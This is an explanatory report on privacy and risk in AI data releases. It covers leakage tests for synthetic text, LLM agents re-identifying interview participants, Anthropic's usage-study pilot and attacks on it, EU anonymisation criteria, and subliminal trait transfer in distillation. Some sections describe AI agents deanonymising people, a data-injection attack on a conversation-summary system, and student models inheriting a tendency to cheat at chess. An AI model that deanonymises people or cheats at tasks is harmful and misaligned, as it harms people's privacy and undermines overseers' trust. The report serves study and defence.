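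In one experiment, Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on fictitious financial documents and generated 100,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic documents contained 763 personal details that matched the original data, 492 from the training set and 271 from the holdout set. The 271 holdout matches were phantoms, because the model had not been trained on those documents, and the researchers describe them as over 35% of the total. The proportion of matches that would have occurred without training on the people concerned is probably about twice that. The two sets are about the same size, so roughly 271 of the 492 training matches would have occurred anyway. That leaves about 221 matches, or 29% of the total, to attribute to the training.

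#### The statistical tests

The feature-match test asks whether too many of the matches belong to the training set. If the generator had learned nothing from the data, each person's matches would fall in the training set with a probability of one half. With m matches in total, of which dᵢ belong to person i, the test rejects "learned nothing" at the 5% level if the number of training matches is at least:

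m/2 + √(½ × ln(20) × Σdᵢ²)

For the financial documents, m/2 is 381.5 and the second term is about 42, so the threshold is about 423. The 492 training matches exceed it.

The sum of squares accounts for multiple matches from one person. A single copied passage of 30 words contains 155 different sequences of 11 to 20 words, all of which are in the same set. In rewritten comments from the *New York Times* website, 1,358 of 1,368 matching sequences came from the training set, but the test did not reject the "learned nothing" hypothesis because too many of the matches came from a few people.

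The same counts give a lower bound on ε. The odds that a given person is in the training set start at 1 to 1, so under ε-DP the expected share of matches from the training set is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). In the financial data, subtracting the margin of 42 from 492 leaves 450, or 59% of the matches. Odds of 59 to 41 imply ε is at least 0.36.

The user-match test predicts which individuals were in the training set. It gives each person a score, such as the number of their rare details that appear in the synthetic text, and predicts that the person was in the training set if the score is high enough. The share of correct predictions gives a second lower bound on ε, and the scores also give an AUC.

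#### Results

The table shows the user-match bounds on ε for each class, with the highest AUC from either word sequences or meaning:

| Data | Method | ε, personal details | ε, word sequences | ε, meaning | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper comments | Rewriting | 0 | 0.65 | 5.28 | 0.93 |
| Tweets | Rewriting | 0 | 1.29 | 5.01 | 0.86 |
| Job postings | Rewriting | 2.30 | 0.02 | 2.73 | 0.75 |
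| Financial documents | Rewriting | 0 | 2.04 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Financial documents | Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 3.24 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Fictitious people's online posts | Fine-tuning | 1.13 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Financial documents | DP fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |

Rewriting gave the worst results, even though the researchers told the model to leave out personal information. For the newspaper comments, a bound of 5.28 means that at least 99.5% of the attacker's "yes" guesses would be right. The model removed names and numbers fairly well but kept the substance. One commenter had complained that football's governing body would never cancel titles won by clubs owned by drug traffickers. The rewritten comment made the same complaint about the same clubs in different words. The word-pair attack from *The Canary's Echo* reached an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.53 on the six rewritten datasets, so an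 auditor who relied on it would have missed most of this leakage.

The instruction to remove personal details can also fail, as it did with job postings. Of 121 details that survived rewriting, 116 came from the training set and five from the holdout set.

DP fine-tuning with ε = 10 reduced the matching personal details in the financial data from 763 to 26, 15 from the training set and 11 from the holdout set. Phantoms fell from 271 to 11, possibly because the noise also kept the model from learning what such details usually look like. All the lower bounds on ε were zero for the DP text, but with only 26 matches, the feature-match test could have detected a leak only if more than 20 had come from the training set. On a third dataset, of fictitious personal profiles, the planted-record attack had small but statistically significant success against the DP text, with an AUC of 0.56, which is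 well within what ε = 10 allows.

The reported figures for personal details are consistent, but some of those for word sequences are not. For two of the fine-tuned datasets, the feature-match lower bound for word sequences is higher than the share of matches that the training set actually had (0.827 against 58% for the financial documents). A lower bound can't exceed the estimate it comes from, so either the bounds or the counts are wrong.

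The holdout comparison also can't detect leaks from pretraining. If the base model's pretraining data included the whole dataset, copied from the web, the model would reproduce details from both sets equally often, and the test would count them all as phantoms. The researchers used public datasets, so this may have happened. Phantoms can do harm too. For example, a synthetic message about treatment for alcohol dependence could contain a real person's phone number by chance, and anyone who called it would assume that its owner had been treated. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend telling decision-makers about phantoms as well as leaks.

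### How the text tests correspond to the tabular ones

Most of the text tests adapt a measure that already exists for tables:

| Text test | Closest tabular measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matching personal details | Replicated uniques | One string is enough, without a list of key variables |
| Regurgitated word sequences | Identical match share | Counts fragments instead of whole records |
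| Semantic reconstruction | Distance to closest record | Concentrates on the most isolated records instead of the 5th percentile of all distances |
| Training and holdout comparison | The consensus panel's comparison of insiders and outsiders | Adds a significance test and a lower bound on ε |
| Word-pair attack, and Sun and colleagues' 32 scores | Shadow-model membership attacks | Wording and embeddings replace column averages, with only four reference files or models |
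| Second model trained on the synthetic text | RAPID, in part | Tests membership, whereas RAPID predicts a sensitive attribute |
| Planted records | None | The auditor adds artificial records to the real training data |

*SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for differentially private text generators, uses a shadow-model attack on outlier records that relies only on the released text. It compares the attack's success rate with the highest rate that each ε allows.

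Several tabular measures have no counterpart among these text tests. Reiter and Mitra's identification probability requires a row for each respondent and a fixed set of attributes, and a set of messages has neither. DiSCO, the correct attribution probability and RAPID all measure whether an intruder who knows some facts about a person can infer another, such as whether the vet relapsed. For a table, the agency picks the column to protect and looks up the true answer. For text, the office would first have to turn the messages into a table, for example by having a model record each writer's occupation, district and drinking. That table would probably leave out details such as the Hendersons' herd.

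## User data released by AI developers, and attempts to re-identify people in it

A developer can release data from real conversations without turning them into synthetic text, either by publishing what people said with some details removed or by publishing only descriptions of large groups of conversations. Anthropic has done both. In December 2025 it released 1,250 interview transcripts, and researchers soon identified some of the people in them. In August 2026 it released descriptions of conversations from three studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations, after outside testers had tried and failed to identify any user.

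### Interviews published with consent

Anthropic Interviewer is a tool that uses Claude to interview people by text. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a first test on 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists, all recruited through crowdworker platforms. Each interview took 10 to 15 minutes and covered how the person used AI at work. All the participants agreed to let Anthropic publish their transcripts, and Anthropic redacted some details before publishing them.

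The interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent research project, from the initial idea to the final output. Published papers describe the same projects under their authors' names, so an intruder can use the scientific literature as a public register and the details of a project as key variables. These details are unusually identifying because often only one team has applied a particular method to a particular problem, whereas thousands of people may share an age band and a district.

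In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tested this with widely available AI tools that can search the web. A language model picked out 24 transcripts in which scientists mentioned published work. Another model looked for matching publications and rated its confidence in each match. It gave its highest rating in seven cases, and Li confirmed six of them by comparing the transcript with the publication. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have only one author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a team. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

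Several interviewees revealed their identities gradually, by answering the AI interviewer's follow-up questions with details that were identifying only in combination. In the seventh case, the paper was probably still under review, but the search found related work by mostly the same authors. Li expects more transcripts to become identifiable as more papers appear.

Some interviewees had said they doubted their technical skills or had criticised their collaborators. Others had described uses of AI that an employer or a journal might not allow. A day after the release, Li wrote to Anthropic suggesting that it withdraw the dataset and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an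 additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing further by 8 January 2026.

That reply is reasonable if the participants understood what they were agreeing to. But the script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that what people shared "won't be personally attributed to you", which they could easily have taken as a promise of anonymity. The participants' consent also doesn't cover the collaborators they criticised. For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic tells participants that it may share their data with selected outside researchers or journalists, in line with choices they make during the session.

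### How many scientists were identified

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, attacked the same transcripts a few weeks later. They chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and gave an AI agent a profile of each. The agent named 11 people, but the researchers rejected two of the names because the transcripts contradicted them. For the other 22, the agent either refused the task or gave no name.

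The two papers quote success rates that look inconsistent, mainly because they divide by different numbers:

| | Li | Lermen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts tried | 24 | 33 |
| Confident matches by the AI | 7 | 11 |
| Matches the researchers accepted | 6 | 9 |
| Accepted matches as a share of transcripts tried | 25% | 27% |
| Accepted matches as a share of all 125 scientists | 4.8% | 7.2% |

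Li matched transcripts to publications, while Lermen and colleagues named people, so the two papers' counts measure slightly different things. Neither paper published the names, so readers cannot tell how many scientists are in both sets. If every accepted match is right, the attacks together re-identified between 9 and 15 scientists.

There is no ground truth for the interviews, so Lermen and colleagues had to judge the matches themselves. They report a precision of 82% (9 of 11 names correct). With so few names, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 95%. Some of the 22 failures were refusals, so an agent with weaker safeguards might have identified more people.

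### Matching accounts on a large scale

To measure accuracy properly, Lermen and colleagues needed people whose identities they already knew, so they found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent to find each person on the web. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 67%. Recall is the share of identifiable people the attack correctly identifies. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

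They also built a system for matching large sets of accounts. Language models summarise what each account reveals about its owner, shortlist similar accounts and judge which is the best match. The comparison method is based on a well-known attack from the 2000s, which matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The table shows recall when the attacker gives only answers certain enough to be right 99% of the time:

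| Task | Candidate accounts | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match one user's posts in different film communities on Reddit | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match one user's Reddit posts from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | Close to 0% | About 33% |

Users who revealed more were much easier to re-identify. In the film communities, where the models saw only opinions about films, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. The size of the candidate pool had less effect. When the pool of Hacker News accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%.

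People who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than people who try to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for that reason, but argue that a careful attacker would not make more false matches on other people. Precision also depends on how many accounts have a match to find, as it does for membership attacks:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

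Here π is the share of accounts that have a match and TPR is the recall. FMR is the share of accounts with a match that the attacker matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of accounts without a match that the attacker matches to someone.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that recall stays at about 9%, with 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. That estimate is much less certain than the others, because it requires an FPIR of about one in a million and they tested only about 5,000 accounts that had no match. Even if none of these produced a false match, the true FPIR could be as high as 0.06%, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%. This uncertainty matters less for the interviews, because a scientist who discusses a published paper almost certainly has a match.

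### Publishing descriptions of conversations

The 2026 pilot used Anthropic Insights, the system formerly called Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) names the three partners as a Stanford laboratory that studies how people work with AI, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) sets out how each study worked:

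1. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as what task the user was working on.
2. They tried the questions on WildChat, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots, and revised them.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions.
4. Claude answered them for about 250,000 real conversations from April and May 2026. The system tallied the multiple-choice answers, grouped similar open-ended answers into clusters and wrote a description of each cluster. It dropped clusters with too few accounts or conversations.
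5. Anthropic staff read every cluster description and redacted or removed some.
6. The researchers received the results, which Anthropic later published.

The researchers never saw a conversation. The arrangement closely resembles a validation server, with WildChat in place of the synthetic file, and has the same weakness that the stand-in data may differ from the real data in ways that matter. WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's traffic does. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the real data, and nobody could check the answers by reading the conversations.

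The pilot kept the conversations in what the Five Safes framework calls a safe setting, but released the outputs to everyone, so the outputs have to be safe on their own. Staff redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations. These figures are weak evidence about privacy, because Anthropic mainly reports removing descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

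### Minimum sizes and subtraction

Dropping small clusters corresponds to an agency's threshold rule for small counts. Counting accounts as well as conversations is sensible, because otherwise one heavy user's conversations could make a cluster large enough to keep.

A threshold protects people less reliably when the output is text. If a table reports that 50 people in a district are unemployed, the statement is true of all 50. But a model's description of a cluster of 50 conversations might include a detail from only one of them, and readers couldn't tell this from the cluster's size. Tamkin and colleagues say that such rich descriptions make it difficult to apply formal guarantees such as k-anonymity or differential privacy. They instead test the results and use several layers of protection: Claude leaves private information out of its answers and descriptions, the system drops small clusters,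 and a model then removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. An internal audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final clusters.

Three of these four layers depend on a model's judgement of what is private, and the manual review adds a human judgement. The system never calculates a limit on one user's influence or, as Reiter and Mitra's method does, the probability that an intruder could identify a user. Errors in the descriptions provide some accidental protection. In an earlier validation, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description, so an intruder who correctly places someone in a cluster could still draw a false conclusion about them. A false conclusion is also a harm, particularly as Anthropic warns that the descriptions tend to exaggerate bad behaviour.

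Readers can use subtraction to recover a tally that was withheld for falling below the threshold. In Anthropic's example, a cluster has 100 conversations, and the published results classify 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as showing medium frustration. The system suppresses the count for high frustration because it is too small, but a reader can subtract the other two from the total and find that it is one.

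A statistical agency would normally prevent this by suppressing a second number or making the figures coarser. Whole percentages, for instance, hide more in larger clusters. With 1,000 conversations, the same 70% and 29% would leave anywhere from 2 to 20 in the third category. Anthropic treats a recovered count as a harm only if it helps to reveal something about an identifiable person or organisation. That seems reasonable for frustration, but less so if the question were whether the user had mentioned a criminal record. The fix is also easy enough that there is little reason not to make it.

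### The threat model and the motivated intruder

Before publishing, Anthropic wrote down what it was trying to prevent. Its threat model, since updated, lists four harms:

| Harm | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|
| Linking a person to their use of Claude | A named person discussed their bankruptcy |
| Learning a sensitive fact about a person | A particular person has a serious illness |
| Learning a fact about a small group | Something sensitive about the members of a local congregation |
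| Learning an organisation's secrets | A company's unannounced product plans |

The first two are identity and attribute disclosure. The third is useful because people can suffer from what others learn about their group, even if nobody knows which member the information is about.

Anthropic based its imagined attacker on the "motivated intruder" in a test used by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes this intruder as a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone and uses the internet, libraries, public records and AI chatbots. The intruder may also question people who know the target. Such intruders include journalists, stalkers, estranged partners and researchers who want to show that a dataset is unsafe. To succeed, the intruder needs a degree of certainty that the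 information is about one person and not another, so a lucky guess does not count as success.

Anthropic assumed an attacker who knows how the system works, uses the most capable AI models and can obtain anything publicly available. The attacker can succeed without narrowing a cluster to one person. Narrowing it to twenty possible people might be acceptable if the cluster is about swimming, but not if it is about ending a relationship. A statistical agency would usually set this number in advance, whereas Anthropic leaves it to be judged case by case.

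Anthropic gave the threat model and the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 in Claude credits and an offer of more. The researchers had two weeks to identify users or cause any of the other harms, and did neither. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description had kept distinctive wording from the software.

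This was harmless because many unrelated people use the project, but it shows that distinctive wording can remain after every layer of summarising and review. The protection came from the number of users rather than the removal of identifying details. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and run the Imperial team's linking method on future releases itself.

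### What two weeks of testing cannot show

The Imperial result is good evidence that a skilled outsider cannot easily identify users from this release. But the search was open-ended and found nobody, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate, or even an upper limit on one. Anthropic could calculate a limit in a future study by adding volunteers' conversations to the data, much as auditors plant records in training data. If testers searched for 100 such volunteers and found none, Anthropic could say with 95% confidence that the success rate against such people was below about 3%.

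The test also used only public information. The ICO warns that relatives and colleagues may recognise someone whom a stranger could not, which is the "nosy neighbour" problem. A colleague who knows that someone used Claude for an unusual project has information that the Imperial researchers could not look up. Random sampling gives some protection, because each study used a small part of Claude's traffic and the colleague cannot be sure that the conversation was included.

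Anthropic also excluded attackers who add their own conversations to the data. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested such an attack in *CLIOPATRA*, using invented medical conversations on a local copy of the system. They recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and almost all of their answers were right. Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical against the real system, partly because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards, and because an attacker's conversations would have to be picked at random from a very large volume. Annamalai and colleagues reply that as more outside researchers take part, more people will know about studies in advance. The laboratory result shows that the layers of protection can all fail together, but neither it nor the Imperial test establishes how likely the attack is in practice.

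A re-identification test covers only one release at one point in time. The ICO advises organisations to reassess the risk when new attacks or datasets appear. In its example, a public authority released statistics about a programme for three years, then refused to release them in the fourth because there were fewer participants and more press coverage.

### The European draft guidelines

On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the European Union's data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for public consultation. The guidelines explain when data are anonymous and so fall outside European data protection law. Under the guidelines, an intruder can identify someone, even without a name, by distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently.

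The draft has three criteria, which Anthropic also uses to assess its releases:

| Criterion | Data meet it if | Closest idea in disclosure control |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of values belongs to only one person | Uniqueness |
| No Linkage | Nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset | Identity disclosure |
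| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual | Attribute disclosure and membership inference |

The wording for linkage follows a summary by the law firm William Fry. Data are anonymous if they meet all three criteria. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to investigate further.

An inference is "meaningful" only if it could affect the person and depends on the released data rather than on general knowledge. To check this, the EDPB suggests producing the release with and without the person's record. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from a general pattern. Differential privacy limits how much difference one person's record can make, and the consensus panel's holdout test estimates that difference. The EDPB therefore agrees with the panel rather than with the broader definition that Templ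 and colleagues use. For example, a bank might use anonymised records of old loans to infer that a new applicant is unlikely to repay. That conclusion is personal data about the applicant, but it does not make the old records personal data, because it rests on a general pattern.

The criteria apply to totals too, since a reader may be able to subtract one from another, as with the breweries. The absence of certain values can also reveal information. If everyone in a team answers a survey and no score is above 3, the manager knows that every member is critical.

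According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the biggest change from the 2014 guidance is that the same data can be anonymous for one recipient but not for another. An organisation can assess what each recipient could realistically do, or it can ignore the differences between them, which is simpler and more cautious. This flexibility helps with controlled access but not much with an open release, where the recipients may include the target's friends and investigative journalists. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody will be motivated to identify people. It does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, and it expects AI agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper.

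#### Applying the criteria to the two releases

The interviews contain a detailed record for each person, and researchers have linked some of those records to named publications, so at least part of the dataset is not effectively anonymous. Under the draft, an organisation that cannot make every person in a dataset effectively anonymous should treat the whole dataset as personal data, unless it handles the identifiable records separately. A few identifiable scientists could therefore lead to all 1,250 transcripts being treated as personal data. This would not by itself make releasing the transcripts unlawful, because Anthropic relied on consent rather than anonymity.

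The cluster descriptions come much closer to meeting the criteria. The difficult case is the cluster with a single high-frustration conversation. That combination of cluster and frustration level belongs to one person, so it fails the first criterion if the criterion is read literally. The EDPB would then ask whether anyone could use the combination to single out that person. Anthropic may well be right that nobody could, but it would have to answer the question for each such case instead of excluding all recovered counts from consideration.

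### Releases by other developers

Anthropic believes its pilot is the first in which outside researchers have run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. Several other providers have built systems that summarise conversations, and have published findings on general use, economic patterns and health. Annamalai and colleagues note that one such system, Urania, offers formal privacy guarantees, while the others chain several informal protections, as Anthropic's does. They attacked Anthropic's system because it was the only well-documented one that made strong privacy claims. The others did not publish enough detail, such as their prompts, for the researchers to run the same test, so the lack of known attacks on them does not show that they are safer.

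## Model outputs released as training data

Unlike Anthropic's interviews and cluster descriptions, which came from real people's conversations, many AI datasets are not derived from a private file. A developer publishes its model's answers and written reasoning for others to train on, or other companies collect the answers themselves. Training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher) is a form of distillation.

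Model outputs released as training data can contain text that the teacher model memorised from its own training data. They can also pass on the teacher's abilities and behavioural traits such as a political preference or a tendency to cheat. Disclosure control methods partly apply to memorised text because it comes from particular people. A privacy budget for each person does little to limit the transfer of abilities or traits, which belong to the whole model.

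### Open datasets and their publishers' checks

The chip company NVIDIA releases synthetic training data with its language models. The report on one of these models, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), lists collections on law, factual recall and moral scenarios. Adding the legal collection to a smaller model's training raised that model's average score on a set of legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7.

*EngGPT2* (2026) describes another NVIDIA dataset. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, two Chinese families of open models, generated questions and worked solutions for it in mathematics, science and coding. Anyone who distributes a model trained on this dataset must also meet conditions in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

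*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA filtered the training data for a smaller model. The company removed malformed examples, material with unsuitable licences and repetitive reasoning. Its audits also found that answers from some teacher models occasionally favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, so the company removed answers containing phrases such as "our values".

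Smaller developers may struggle to establish which model wrote their data. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose developers did not let frontier models write the replies it learned from. An audit still found frontier-model text in the training data, and frontier models had generated two public Tamil instruction sets that the developers used. The developers had also used two text-scanning tools whose terms restrict training on the output or extend to the trained model. They asked both providers for permission, but neither had granted it by 26 October 2026.

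These checks cover quality, licences and visible content. A keyword filter that removes answers praising a political party still can't remove a preference that doesn't show in the wording.

### Memorised text

Commercial models can reproduce long passages of their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in August and September 2025. They recovered nearly all of four books from one model and most of a book from two others. But most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the book.

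In those tests, researchers deliberately asked for the books. For ordinary requests, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that 7% to 15% of the output matched text on the web, counting strings of at least 50 characters. Fifty characters is only about eight words, which can easily match by coincidence. Cooper (2026) writes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. Cooper criticises a study that reported recovering up to 90% of a book by counting runs of just five matching words in roughly 100 times as much generated text as the book contained.

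A better check compares results on training text with results on similar text the model never saw. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave an open model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, and about a quarter as often for comparable passages from outside its training data. So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. The holdout comparison for synthetic records uses the same reasoning, and the matches on unseen passages correspond to phantom disclosures.

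A developer can run this check on its own model's outputs before publishing them, using text written after training ended as the baseline. Someone who publishes outputs from another company's model usually can't, because only that company knows what the model was trained on.

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found that student models inherited little of what their teacher had memorised. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that a student-sized model did not memorise in ordinary training. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token reproduced 18 of them. A student that learned from the teacher's written text instead reproduced 2.7 times as many such passages. But both students trained on the same web pages as the teacher, so the figures may not hold for a release of new answers.

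Publishing a model's output probabilities can disclose items that a search of the released file would not find. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), student models trained on a teacher model's probabilities for some memorised items could also answer questions about items that were not in the students' training set.

### Abilities

Developers disagree more about who may use distillation than about whether it works. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

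The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation, which named six companies and described distillation as the core of those companies' strategy. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, 2026).

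An openly published dataset could transfer a model's abilities to competitors without any fraudulent accounts. After Nemotron 3 Nano's initial training, NVIDIA trained it on over 18 million examples, a number similar to the 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. A developer that published its best model's answers on that scale would give every competitor much of what the three laboratories allegedly took.

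There is also a good case for sharing. The legal collection improved a small model considerably, and developers working in languages such as Tamil have few other sources of instruction data. Outsiders can test a published dataset for problems. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before restricting distillation. For a particular release, that depends on what its users could already do with other open data. Another million school mathematics solutions would add little, but detailed reasoning about how to break into computer systems might add a lot.

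### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and co-authors reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment:

1. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt, or standing instruction, saying that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time.
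2. They asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and collected 30,000 answers.
3. They removed every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a student on those answers. The student started from the same base model as the teacher, but without the system prompt.
5. They fine-tuned a control student on number sequences from the same model without the animal prompt.
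6. They asked both students to name their favourite animal.

Students trained on the teacher's numbers named several of the animals more often than the control students did. The effect could be very large when the prompt named a person instead of an animal. With Donald Trump in the prompt, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier trained to separate the panda teacher's number sequences from the control sequences did barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53.

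Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that more complicated behaviour can pass in the same way. They filtered the training data to remove any reference to the task:

| What the researchers measured | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at counting letters | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% (base model) |
| Answers in French when the question includes a woman's name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% (same students, men's names) |
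| Attempts to cheat at computer chess | Nearly all games | 58.3% | 10.9% (base model) |

The letter-counting student was trained on ordinary answers to unrelated instructions, and the other students were trained on numbers. In the chess experiment, students of a teacher without the cheating tendency cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers alone does not explain the result.

#### Why a shared starting point matters

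*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a small version of the experiment. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits. It also has extra outputs that are not trained directly but change as the rest of the network does. A student network that starts from the same weights as the teacher did is trained only to copy those extra outputs on images of random noise. It never sees a digit or a label, but it still learns something about recognising digits.

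Cloud and co-authors proved a result that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. If J measures how those outputs respond to each weight, the gap between the two models' outputs is about JΔ. For squared error, the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is:

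Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so to a first approximation the step never moves the student away from the trait. It moves the student towards the trait whenever the teacher's change affects the unrelated outputs at all.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the strength of the trait is twice the first weight plus the second. Training raises the teacher's first weight by 2 and its second by 1. On an unrelated input, the output is the first weight minus the second, so the teacher's output is 1 higher than the student's. Training the student to narrow this gap raises its first weight by 0.1 and lowers its second by 0.1. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the trait still grows by 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1.

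If the student has a different base model, the gap also reflects every other difference between the two models, so the step may not move the student towards the trait. Even with a shared base model, the proof covers only the first step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the proof does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher may pass on a smaller share of its change if it has moved far from the starting point.

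The proof also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the animal experiment only its prompt had changed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They found that the prompt shifts the model's internal activity in roughly one direction, and that training on the numbers teaches the student a similar shift. When they cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, the students learned almost nothing of the trait. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them.

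#### Where the effect fails

Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron on the letter-counting data from a Qwen teacher, and it scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control at 9.3%. Direct training raised its score to 80.9%, so it could learn the task. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of their three models, Ministral, even though it served as both teacher and student. Some animals also became less popular with students trained on numbers from those animals' teachers.

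The training method also matters. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. One student model gave wolves as its answer 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from its training and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the base model.

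A dataset can carry a teacher model's trait even when students trained on it don't show that trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes recovering the teacher's trait from datasets that had no visible effect on students under the standard training settings. Students did show the effect after small changes to the training, such as updating only the part of the model that represents input tokens. The paper also cites research in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's answers covered a wide range of subjects, as most useful datasets do.

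Keeping a base model private therefore gives a company some protection against passing traits to outsiders' models, but it doesn't protect the company's own next model if that starts from the same base. Open models offer less protection, because outsiders can fine-tune the same base. For example, anyone who fine-tunes Qwen3 on the Qwen-written part of NVIDIA's dataset may be using the same base as the model that wrote the data without knowing it.

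### Why a per-person guarantee does not limit abilities or traits

To extend a differential privacy (DP) guarantee from one unit to a group of k units, imagine changing them one at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε, so all of them together can multiply it by at most e^(kε). If a publisher somehow protected each record in a file of model outputs with ε = 0.1, the guarantee would weaken like this:

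| Records in the group | ε for the group | Highest belief an attacker could reach from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | No meaningful limit |

A trait can influence every record the teacher writes, so the relevant group is the whole file. In the number experiments, the file has 10,000 records.

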